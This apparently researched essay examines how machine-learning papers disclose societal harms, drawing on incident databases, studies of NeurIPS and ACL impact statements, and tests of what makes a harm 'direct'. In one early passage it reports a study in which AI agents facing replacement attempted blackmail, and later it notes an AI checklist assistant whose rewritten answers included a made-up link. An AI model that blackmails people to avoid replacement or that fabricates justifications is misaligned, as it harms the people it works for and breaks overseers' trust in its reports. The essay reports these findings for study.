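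Every employer has the same 10% error rate in both situations, so a paper that honestly reports that rate does not reveal the difference. Better accuracy does not always solve the problem either. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate for each member alone.

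AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can also do harm by pursuing goals that nobody set. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models from several companies handle email at a simulated firm. In one scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody had told the models to harm anyone, but Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

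In that scenario the firm was using the agent as intended, to manage email. The agent's threat suited its goal, so it was not a mistake like a false face match. An author could stretch "incorrect results" to include blackmail, but the usual remedy is greater accuracy, and a more capable agent might only write a more effective threat.

### How other schemes divide the same harms

Other schemes handle some of these cases better. NeurIPS's own Code of Ethics asks authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill through its "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". The EU AI Act, besides its bans, regulates many systems according to the use their providers intend and the misuse they could foresee. Two more schemes, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are international safety standards for road vehicles.

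*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides risks into accidents, misuse and structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar division. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and labels each by its cause.

| Scheme | Categories | What it separates that the other schemes tend to merge |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics, on safety | Direct application, side effects, potential misuse | Harm that is the point of a use, and harm to people it was not aimed at |
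| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse | Misuse that a provider should expect, and misuse it could not expect |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Malfunctions, and shortcomings of a function that has not malfunctioned | A broken part, and a design that is inadequate when every part works |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, misuse, structure | A single person's or system's failure, and pressure on everybody involved |
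| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Within malfunctions, unreliable systems and loss of control |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause (human or AI), intent, timing | Who caused a harm, whether it was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment |

The car standards give the clearest account of what went wrong with the hospital algorithm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, and it distinguishes poor specification from poor performance. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The hospital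 algorithm also had a poor specification. It predicted costs well, but its developers should have had it predict something else.

The AI Act is more helpful than the checklist for the police sketches because it specifies whose intention counts. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, and it counts the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation as evidence. A vendor that advertises its software for sketch searches therefore can't later call such a search misuse. A user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal duties. The Act would not help with Minab, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

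Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category of structure fits Minab better. They argue that the ideas of accident and misuse direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. A structural explanation goes further back, to the incentives that would have led most people in the same position to act similarly. If commanders reward the number of targets struck, replacing one hurried officer with another will probably change little. The employers who share a hiring program also fit this category, since the harm can occur without any of them doing anything unusual.

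One advantage of the three categories over these schemes is that they make an author consider separately what happens when a system is right and when it is wrong. The AI Act's "intended purpose" covers both cases, and someone who thinks only in terms of accidents and misuse could overlook the harm from a camera that correctly identifies everyone at a protest. The NeurIPS phrase "side effects" would cover some of that harm, but it does not mention errors.

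### What incident databases record about intent

Collections of real cases might show how common each kind of harm is, but their totals differ widely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by a nonprofit, held 1,460 incidents according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). The OECD's figures are larger partly because it uses language models to sort news articles.

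Several projects label these records by intent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause and subject. The causal labels include whether the harm was intentional. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also sorted some of the earlier incidents into accidents, deliberate or expected harms, and unclear cases. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the existing classifications across the full database, so there is no complete count by intent.

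Smaller collections don't fill this gap. Marchal and colleagues collected only cases of misuse, and Raji and colleagues collected only failures of the technology. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, from 2024, classified 35% of its risks as intentional, 37% as unintentional, and the rest as unclear. But these are risks that people had written about, and a risk can appear in many papers without ever having happened.

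Even a complete count would be hard to translate into the checklist's categories, because the repository labels harm by whether somebody expected the harmful outcome, while the checklist classifies it by whether the makers intended the use. A judge who carelessly relies on the wrong risk score and a camera that misreads a licence plate both cause unintentional harm, but only the judge's case involves misuse. In Minab, the strike was deliberate but the killing of schoolchildren presumably was not, so the repository's label would depend on which of the two the coder was labelling.

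The records also cover some kinds of harm better than others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor find their cases in news articles. A deepfake of a politician is easy to report because there is a victim, a culprit and a picture. Researchers found the bias in the hospital algorithm only by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 patients, and no patient could have seen it in a single score. Harm under correct operation is especially likely to be missing, because journalists have no accident to report when, for example, a person stays away from a protest.

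Incident counts also depend on how a project defines an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from three databases and arrived at 1,901 incidents, far fewer than the OECD monitor alone lists. It included only cases in which harm had occurred, excluded ordinary malware unless AI was part of how it worked, and treated a harmful event and the lawsuits that followed as one incident. Without that last rule, cases that end up in court would be counted several times. News coverage is also highly repetitive. The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

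Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and laws require reports only of serious cases. The figures probably are far too low, but their rise does not show that harm more than doubled in two years, since journalists may also have become more interested in such incidents. Voluntary reports in aviation have a similar problem. NASA, which collects them from people who work in the industry, warns that they cannot show how often something happens or establish a stable trend.

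Labels for causes can mislead even when the facts of an incident are well known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which the database attributed to "distributional bias", a flaw in the training data. That label leaves out anything users did to provoke the chatbot. In 2016, for instance, users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist remarks, which was misuse as well as a failure of design.

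Compulsory reports from companies could give better evidence. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, including the outputs that contributed to it. An investigator could use that information to tell whether the system was wrong or its user ignored a correct warning.

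## What authors write in their disclosures

The statements and checklist answers in published papers show what harm researchers expected, or at least were willing to put in print, whereas incident records describe harm after it has happened. Several groups have counted and classified these disclosures. The studies below show how much authors write, which subjects they choose and what they think the conference is asking. None of them counts misuse, harm under correct operation and harm from incorrect outputs separately, so they can't show how often authors miss each category.

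Most of this evidence is several years old. The large counts cover papers from 2020 to 2023 and exclude ICML papers. ICML offers authors a ready-made sentence saying that no particular consequence needs highlighting.

### How many authors write a statement

Ashurst and colleagues collected every statement from NeurIPS 2020, the year the conference made them compulsory. The mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

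About 10% of papers opted out. To find them, the researchers treated any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They labelled 185 as opt-outs, including 45 borderline cases. The true figure may be a little higher, since a longer statement can also say only that there is nothing to discuss.

The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. The other three quarters of theory papers had a statement, although NeurIPS had said it was optional for very theoretical work.

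Among application papers, disclosures in natural language processing averaged 223 words even without the GPT-3 paper, while those in computer vision averaged 166. Length is a poor measure of quality, but computer vision researchers had plenty to discuss, since their field supplies much of the technology for surveillance.

Far fewer authors discussed societal impact once NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with the checklist. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. They also read 12 of the 1,566 papers the search had excluded and found no discussion in any of them. If one in ten of the excluded papers did discuss societal impact, a sample of 12 would still include none of those papers more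 than a quarter of the time. Even then, the share would rise only to about 40%.

Two other studies cover language research, where ethics sections are usually optional. *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022) looks at long papers from the ACL's annual meeting. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) searches the ACL's online archive.

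| Papers | Was a statement compulsory? | Share with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Yes | 90%, leaving out the opt-outs |
| NeurIPS 2021 | No | 33% |
| ACL 2021, long papers | No | 16% |
| ACL 2022, long papers | No | 23% |
| ACL archive, 2022 | No | 14% |
| ACL archive, 2023 | No | 23% |

Both studies of language research looked for sections with titles such as "Ethical Considerations", so they would have missed a discussion in a paper's introduction or conclusion. The rows are therefore only roughly comparable, but the gap between compulsory and optional statements is too wide for differences in method to explain.

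### The subjects authors choose

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020. They built their list of subjects as they read.

| Subject | Share of statements | Example of a benefit | Example of a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Cheaper delivery by drones | Loss of privacy as analysis gets cheaper |
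| Bias and fairness | 24% | Correcting a skewed dataset | Genetic scores that are less accurate for non-European patients |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | Safer self-driving cars | A method that fails under attack |
| Privacy | 19.3% | Keeping data on the user's own device | Identifying people from their activity |
| Environment | 10% | Less energy to train a model | The carbon footprint of the method itself |
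| Work | 6.3% | Higher productivity | Unemployment |
| Media | 6% | Detecting fake news | Making fake images |

These shares include any mention of a subject, favourable or unfavourable. A paper that keeps data on people's phones and a paper that makes surveillance cheaper both count towards the 19.3% for privacy. The share of authors who disclosed a harm to privacy must be lower, but the study does not give it. One researcher did the coding and discussed it with the other two, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have made the same choices.

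Several findings suggest that authors prefer to write about benefits. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this measure crude, and it misses benefits described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals. Reading the statements gives better evidence. Nanayakkara and colleagues found some that listed only benefits and others that denied any negative impact. In 2021 NeurIPS asked specifically about negative impacts, yet 36% of the 231 statements that Liu and colleagues read also discussed positive ones, though most of these discussed harms as well.

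Karamolegkou and colleagues gathered 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023. Most consisted of disclaimers, for example that the authors followed the ACL's code of ethics or paid their annotators fairly. More than a third of the papers named no ethical concern. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact.

The researchers also asked 200 people what worried them about language technology. About a quarter of the ordinary users mentioned unemployment, which appeared in only ten of the 1,580 statements. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey covered the technology in general while each statement covers one paper. Even so, ten is very few for a field that automates translation and writing. Authors who consider only errors and misuse will overlook job loss.

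Language models could make such counts much less work, but the first attempts were flawed. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave four small models a statement whose authors did not foresee "any significant harm". Three of the models missed that this was a denial, and one listed "significant harm" among the concerns. Current models are much more accurate, but anyone who uses them to count disclosures should still check a sample by hand, because so many statements are denials.

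### Why the counts do not match the three categories

Disclosures about the same subject, such as privacy or work, can describe different kinds of harm. One statement in the NeurIPS 2020 sample concerns an algorithm that helps community health workers plan their work. The authors warn that a worker who enters data incorrectly could get a wrong recommendation, which is harm from incorrect outputs. They also warn that automated calls and texts could replace the workers, which is harm under correct operation.

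Nanayakkara and colleagues count the second warning under work. They describe the first in a passage on uncertainty, and they also describe authors who warn of malicious users, but they give no numbers for either. The other studies' codes come closer to the three categories, but each combines harms that the checklist separates.

| Study | Closest codes | What the codes combine |
|---|---|---|
| Benotti and Blackburn | Harms | Systems that work, systems that fail, and misuse |
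| Liu and colleagues | Malicious users; improper use | Careless misuse and ordinary limitations, under "improper use" |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | Misinformation; malicious uses; information hazards | Honest errors and deliberate falsehoods, under "misinformation" |

Benotti and Blackburn checked whether each section mentioned who might be harmed if the technology "functions as intended, or if it fails". The official guidance for a 2022 language conference had listed failure, bias and misuse separately. Benotti and Blackburn merged these three and kept only harm to vulnerable groups as a separate category. They explained that this category seemed better defined and that it is less clear what counts as misuse.

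Liu and colleagues give the only figures directly about misuse. In 14% of the 2021 statements, authors warned of malicious users, mostly people who might make deepfakes or fake news or spy on others. In 18%, they warned about using the method outside the settings it was meant for. Some of those warnings concern careless misuse, while others only point out a technical assumption, such as the kind of noise in an image. Liu and colleagues had no category for harm under correct operation, but they recommend that authors also consider harm from well-intentioned users, because focusing on bad actors could narrow the discussion.

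Karamolegkou and colleagues used risk areas from an earlier list of harms from language models, and these have the same difficulty. "Information hazards" includes both data breaches and surveillance. A data breach usually means that something failed, while surveillance is often the purpose of the system.

Ashurst and colleagues have published all the 2020 statements as a dataset, so researchers could study the three categories without collecting new data. Coders would have to agree on each paper's intended use and on what would count as a correct output, though many papers state neither.

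### What authors think the question means

Authors at NeurIPS 2020 interpreted what they were asked to disclose in different ways. Ashurst and colleagues found that some discussed only benefits to society, as they might in a grant application, while others discussed only effects on their own technical field. Some considered only new harms that their work would introduce. Some considered only immediate effects, in one case those within the next six months, and some wrote about whether others could reproduce their results.

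These readings can exclude serious harms. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion more than seven months after the paper on latent diffusion appeared, so with a six-month limit, Rombach and colleagues could have left out the effect of cheap image generation. An author who counts only new kinds of harm could leave deepfakes out of almost any paper on generating images.

Researchers doing theoretical work disagreed about whether it had consequences. In the sample of 300, Nanayakkara and colleagues found 27 statements that reported no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because the work was theoretical. Another 30 called the work theoretical but named possible or indirect consequences, such as better tools against leaks of private information.

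In the summer of 2023, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative...* (2025). Twenty-three of them, including some who worked on responsible AI, confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. Asked about a time when the team had assessed societal harm, one researcher described protecting participants' privacy.

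Two of the interviewees, one in computational biology and one in virtual and augmented reality, at first mentioned only malicious misuse. While working through a draft form by Deng and colleagues, both found ways people might misuse their research by accident. With only two people, this is weak evidence that naming the categories helps authors think of more harms.

### Little time and little reward

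Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Only 16% sought outside help. Many saw the requirement as a burden and were unsure how anyone would assess what they wrote, though some supporters valued the thinking it prompted. The percentages are rough because the sample was small.

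Three years later, 16 of the 25 people Deng and colleagues interviewed similarly said they start thinking about the impact statement only when the paper deadline is close. By then it is too late to change the research, and there is barely time to ask anyone else.

Some researchers also had reasons to keep quiet. A junior researcher working on face-swapping had thought about misuse, especially by users under 18, but did not raise it because the manager was excited about the project. Another interviewee said that layoffs of industry researchers who worked on AI ethics had discouraged people from raising possible harms with their managers. Authors may therefore know of harms that they do not disclose, and readers cannot tell from a count of published statements which authors left harms out and which never thought of any.

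Deng and colleagues' form has separate questions about accidental misuse, malicious abuse and intended use. This is close to the checklist's scheme, but the form does not divide intended use into correct and incorrect outputs. Fifteen research interns at a large company tried it on their current projects and took 81 minutes on average. Fourteen agreed that it would help them draft an impact statement. One had assumed that a tool to assist blind people could do no harm, but changed their mind while filling in the form.

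The interns were volunteers rating their own experience, and they could be satisfied with the form without having answered it well. Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse the answers because doing so would have revealed unpublished projects, so nobody knows which kinds of harm the interns found.

### Who authors hold responsible

Liu and colleagues found that authors often pass responsibility for preventing harm to someone else. Some tell practitioners to take "care" without explaining what to be careful about. Others say that every paper in their subfield has the same problem, or leave the problem to future research. Only 11% of the 231 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had already put into practice. In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered an approximation that uses much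 less computing.

In the interviews, industry researchers passed the responsibility to product teams. One thought it unfair to expect researchers to prevent harm when "the product people are the ones who misuse our research". This is partly an excuse, but some interviewees had little control over what happened to their work. One said that non-disclosure agreements between teams could keep researchers from learning whether a product used their results.

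Misuse is probably the easiest category for authors to admit to, because someone else used the work in a way they never intended. Authors can't shift the blame this way when a system causes harm while operating correctly. The studies are not enough to confirm that authors disclose such harm less often for this reason, but researchers could test this.

### Does ethics review make authors describe more harm?

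Benotti and Blackburn read all 90 ethics sections in the long papers of ACL 2021. They found that 74% described benefits, 52% described harms and 23% described harms to vulnerable groups. Another 20% addressed none of these and mostly contained disclaimers. They recorded only whether a section mentioned a topic, without judging how well it covered it.

Of the 90 papers, 48 had gone through an ethics review. Harms appeared in 69% of the sections in reviewed papers and 43% of those in the rest. These shares imply that about 51 sections describe harms, but Benotti and Blackburn counted 47, so at least one of the figures is slightly off. The gap between reviewed and unreviewed papers is sizeable whichever figure is wrong.

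The comparison can't show whether ethics review made authors describe more harm. Ordinary reviewers had sent those 48 papers to the ethics committee because something about them seemed worrying. Such papers have more harm to describe, and their authors might have described it without the review.

The committee also accepted 28 papers on condition that the authors make changes, which it then checked. Some authors probably added a passage on harm because their acceptance depended on it. The review would then have changed the text, but this would be weak evidence that the authors had thought harder about their work. Comparing each paper as submitted with its published version would show what changed during the review. Benotti and Blackburn had just the published versions, and they suggest only that the review "may be helping".

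Few papers reach an ethics committee. At the NAACL 2021 conference, ordinary reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 papers in the main track, or 8%, and 13 more in two smaller tracks. The committee's chairs dropped some of these, mostly because the reviewer had given no reason, and sent 113 for ethics review. The chairs made recommendations on the 30 of those that the ordinary reviewers had not marked for likely rejection.

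| Recommendation at NAACL 2021 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accept as it is | 11 |
| Accept if the authors make specified changes | 15 |
| Reject on ethical grounds | 4 |

The committee at NAACL wanted to reject four papers, but the chairs of each track made the final decisions. Fewer than four may have failed for ethical reasons alone because, as NAACL's ethics chairs point out, some might not have been accepted anyway. The committee at ACL 2021 rejected none.

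Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing material in 6%. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions every time, but the conference had not yet decided on their papers, so they had a reason to be receptive. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public, and those reviews may well contain the most serious objections.

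### Checklist answers

Checklist answers are even shorter than statements, and researchers have studied them less. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports the best evidence, which comes from a trial at NeurIPS 2024. Authors could submit a draft and its completed checklist to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant commented on each answer, and reviewers never saw the comments.

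The assistant received 234 submissions. A large share of authors had answered N/A to the question on broader impacts. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper a second time, and three of them had changed that answer from N/A to "yes". They may have written a discussion of impacts in the meantime or decided that the draft already contained one. The trial had no comparison group, so they might have made the change without the assistant.

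In a survey afterwards, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, but only 63 people responded, all of them volunteers. Their most common complaint was inaccuracy. The assistant asked for improvements to at least eight of the fifteen answers on every checklist, so its warnings meant little. On the question about the code of ethics, its scores varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers. A newer model would probably be more accurate and consistent.

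Goldberg and colleagues found another problem, which a better model might not solve. They had a second AI system rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers, and the scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, including one with a made-up link to the paper's code. If a conference used such an assistant to screen submissions, authors could improve their answers on broader impacts without disclosing anything more in the paper.

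The answers vary widely among papers from 2026, though a few examples can't show what is typical. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answered "yes" and referred readers to the introduction, the discussion and an appendix. The checklist allows this, but someone who collected only the answers would not learn of any harms.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which presents a system to help AI reviewers recognise papers with long-term impact, warns that researchers could game the system by farming citations and that people could rely too heavily on its scores. This contradicts its answer about the code of ethics, one item earlier on the same page of the form, which says the authors identified no negative societal impacts.

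An ethics section can cover incorrect outputs and misuse in a few sentences. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) traces what became of the plans that authors announce at the end of their papers. It warns that its automatic method makes mistakes, especially on vague statements and badly extracted text, and that nobody should use the results on individual authors for hiring or funding decisions. It does not mention harm from results that are correct and used as intended, though it is hard to think of a serious example in this case.

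## Why researchers disagree about which paths to harm to state

Researchers can agree about what a method might lead to and still disagree about how much of it belongs in the paper. At NeurIPS 2020, about as many theoretical researchers said their work had no consequences as named indirect ones. Researchers who accept the conference's rule about direct paths to harm apply it differently, because "direct" can mean several things.

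### The direct path instruction and its variants

NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but an author who sees "a direct path to any negative applications" should point it out. In the conference's examples, researchers who improve generative models might mention deepfakes, but researchers who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could speed up the training of deepfake models.

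NeurIPS's wording is softer than it first appears. Authors "should" point out a direct path, but in the deepfake example they only "might", and in the template they fill in, it is "legitimate to point out" the deepfakes. Even in its clearest case, NeurIPS seems only to permit disclosure. The template's version also applies if "there is" a direct path, while the website's applies if "you see" one, so an author following the website who never looked for a path has nothing to report.

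Other conferences draw the line elsewhere.

| Conference | What authors should discuss | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Harmful applications to which there is a direct path | Harm that a generic algorithm merely speeds up |
| ICML | Risks "directly associated" with the method, the application or the data | A comprehensive account of general-purpose methods applied in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" |
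| ACL Rolling Review | Potential risks, if they see "a path to any positive or negative applications" | No stated exemption |

ICML's exemption is narrower than NeurIPS's. Researchers who submit an optimiser to ICML could not call faster training of deepfake models unforeseeable or speculative, because NeurIPS uses it as an example. They would need another reason to omit this risk, such as that it is not "directly associated" with their method. ICML also exempts researchers only from a comprehensive discussion, which suggests that a sentence or two might still be appropriate.

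ACL Rolling Review's version of the instruction leaves out the word "direct" and encourages authors to discuss risks rather than telling them to. It also treats a path to a positive application as a reason to consider harm. For example, researchers who write that their translation method could help doctors talk to patients should also consider what happens to a patient when the translation is wrong.

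### Five tests of directness

None of these conferences defines "direct". When researchers explain why they did or did not mention a harm, they rely on at least five tests, usually without separating them:

- **Number of steps.** How many more things do other people have to do before the harm happens?
- **Specificity.** Does the work help with this harm more than it helps with everything else?
- **Addition.** How much easier does the paper make the harm than existing methods already do?
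- **Foreseeability.** Could a competent researcher have predicted the harm at the time?
- **Prevention.** Could the authors do anything to stop the harm, or could only somebody else?

The optimiser Adam is a real example of what NeurIPS exempts. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014, and it became one of the most common ways to train neural networks. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient, which measures how the error changes as that weight changes, and a running average *v* of the gradient's square. It then changes the weight by roughly −α × *m* ÷ √*v*, where α is a step size the researcher chooses. The formula doesn't refer to faces, pictures or any other subject.

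For comparison, suppose another paper releases a trained image generator that makes realistic pictures of people more cheaply than before.

| Test | Adam | The image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Somebody trains a generator, somebody builds an app, and somebody makes a fake | Somebody builds an app, and somebody makes a fake |
| Specificity | Low, because it helps to train a cancer detector just as much | High, because realistic pictures of people are what it produces |
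| Addition | Small for any one model, since other optimisers exist, but repeated across a vast number of models | Large if fakes become much cheaper or more convincing, and otherwise small |
| Foreseeability | Easy to foresee that some users would do harm, but hard in 2014 to foresee which harm | Easy, because deepfakes are well known |
| Prevention | Almost nothing short of not publishing, since anyone can write the algorithm in a few lines of code | Filtering the training data or restricting access to the weights |

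Counting steps is the least reliable of the five. If the second paper had described only a method for generating images, somebody would have had to train a model first, and the difference in the first row would disappear. This happened with Stable Diffusion, whose developers combined the latent diffusion method with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The two techniques are therefore the same number of steps from a nudify app, though hardly anyone would say they are equally close to it.

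Specificity best explains the two NeurIPS examples, and the prevention test usually gives the same result. Researchers who develop a general-purpose method cannot add a safeguard that blocks deepfakes without also blocking cancer detectors, because both use the same method. Researchers who develop an image generator, however, can at least remove nude pictures from its training data.

The tests are more likely to conflict when a method is general but has one obvious effect. For example, a technique that shrinks neural networks works on any network, but its main practical effect is that people can run networks on cheap devices, including cameras.

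### What authors wrote in 2020

The NeurIPS 2020 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote include several such cases, and the researchers who wrote them reached different conclusions. In *3D Multi-bodies*, Biggs and colleagues presented a way to reconstruct people's bodies in 3D from ambiguous images. They called it "an improvement of existing capabilities" and concluded that it was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". They were applying the test of addition, and they may well have been right about their own paper.

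The argument that a paper adds little becomes much weaker when every author makes it. Suppose 20 papers each make a technology 5% more effective. Each author can truthfully make the argument, but together the papers make the technology 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as effective, and no author has disclosed that increase.

*BlockGAN*, which presents a model that generates images of scenes with separate objects, makes a similar comparison with existing tools but still discloses the harm. It says that, "similar to existing image editing software", the model allows manipulations that people could use for fake news. A reader learns both what the misuse is and that it is not new. This seems better than Biggs and colleagues' approach, since it takes only one more sentence and the reader can judge how much the paper adds.

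Lee and colleagues went further in *FleXOR*, a method for storing a network's weights in fewer bits. They warned that common concerns about neural networks, "such as privacy breaching and heavy surveillance", could get worse as their technique made devices cheaper. Under the NeurIPS example of the optimiser, they could probably have left this out, because the method would shrink a network for any purpose. The warning was still useful because cost limits how many cameras can run a neural network, and Lee and colleagues knew how much their method reduced that cost.

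Chao and colleagues also worked on smaller networks but predicted the opposite effect on privacy. Their method prunes a network by removing weights it can do without. They argued that running networks on people's own devices could replace computing in the cloud and "foster the protection of privacy". Both predictions are plausible, but each is incomplete. A smaller network could protect privacy by letting a phone recognise its owner's speech without sending it to a company, but it could also let a cheap camera recognise everyone who passes.

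Some authors wrote sentences that would fit almost any paper in their field. Zhou and colleagues described the benefits of their work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and then added that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". They ended with "Our work is no exception." The warning is true and easy to foresee, but it fails the test of specificity because a reader learns nothing about this method from it. Hoang and colleagues combined the tests of directness and predictability when they called any ethical issues from applying their work to real data "an indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect".

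### Two answers from 2026, and some others

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study why neural networks that could memorise their training data still do well on new data. They propose a measure that researchers can compute from the training run alone. The measure closely tracked the gap between a network's performance on the training data and on new data, across 540 networks trained on one set of images and 99 trained on another. They answer N/A on broader impacts, writing that they are "not aware of a direct path" from this measure to any specific benefit or harm, beyond "the generic effects of progress in learning theory".

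Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, answer "yes". Many language models write out their reasoning in text that people can read. A looped model can instead do extra reasoning by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers analyse existing looped models and call the impact of their own work "negligible", but in an appendix they warn that their field has "a clear negative outcome that must be avoided". When reasoning moves out of text and into internal numbers, they write, "we lose controllability and interpretability". They call for more research on keeping control before anybody deploys such systems at scale.

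The two papers are about equally far from any product, so that distance does not explain the different answers. One explanation is that looped models have a particular harm that a researcher can name in a sentence, while learning theory as a whole does not. The other is that Yang and colleagues answered only for their paper, while Blayney and colleagues also answered for their field.

Blayney and colleagues' approach works well for harms that build up over many papers. Authors can describe the whole trend without claiming to have caused it, which avoids the problem of the 20 small improvements. The approach also lets authors be modest about their own part, perhaps too much so. Blayney and colleagues are worried about looped language models, but their abstract offers "practical guidance for looped language model design", which should help people build them.

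Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) explicitly appeal to specificity in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, which presents a method for estimating how strongly a training procedure favours simple solutions. They acknowledge that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shares "the many risks of advancing AI", but write that none of these risks is "in any way specific to our work".

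An earlier paper by two of the same researchers uses a stricter standard. In *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) develop ways to measure the uncertainty of a popular prediction method. They see no clear pathway to harms or benefits "tied exclusively to our contributions". It is reasonable to ask whether a harm is specific to a paper, but hardly any harm is tied exclusively to one, so this standard would excuse nearly all researchers from stating harms.

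The answer an author ticks can be a poor guide to how much the author discloses. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do engineering work on recommendation systems, answers "no", but its justification lists risks it has not yet discussed in detail, including badly specified rewards, unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users. By contrast, the whole justification in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) is "There is no societal impact of the work performed", which is the template's definition of N/A. The claim is hard to believe, since people mostly study extreme events to prepare for them.

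### The case for stating little

Critics of disclosure rules often object that predictions about distant consequences are guesswork. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that one critic, Eytan Adar, suggested in 2018 that computer scientists' accounts of ethical problems might be closer to "speculative fiction". They also cite other researchers' warning that authors who never speak to the people affected may write abstractly about harms that are unlikely to happen.

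Margarita Boyarskaya, Alexandra Olteanu and Kate Crawford give one reply in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They borrow the writer Arthur C. Clarke's distinction between two kinds of failure in forecasting, failures of nerve and failures of imagination. They argue that failures of nerve have become less of a concern in AI because people now readily believe that AI can solve almost anything. Failures of imagination, in which people picture the future too simply, matter more in their view because of "fast and short research-to-application pipelines". The less time there is between a paper and a product, the less the author has to guess and the less time others have to notice a problem. This reply works well for image generators but poorly for Yang and colleagues' measure, which doesn't lead to an obvious product.

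Another worry is that if a conference demands a statement from everybody, many authors will write something that fits any paper. Prunkl and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate. Under the heading "Impact Statement", *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that create their own tools, has the template's instructions to authors in place of a statement, including the ready-made sentence for papers with nothing to highlight.

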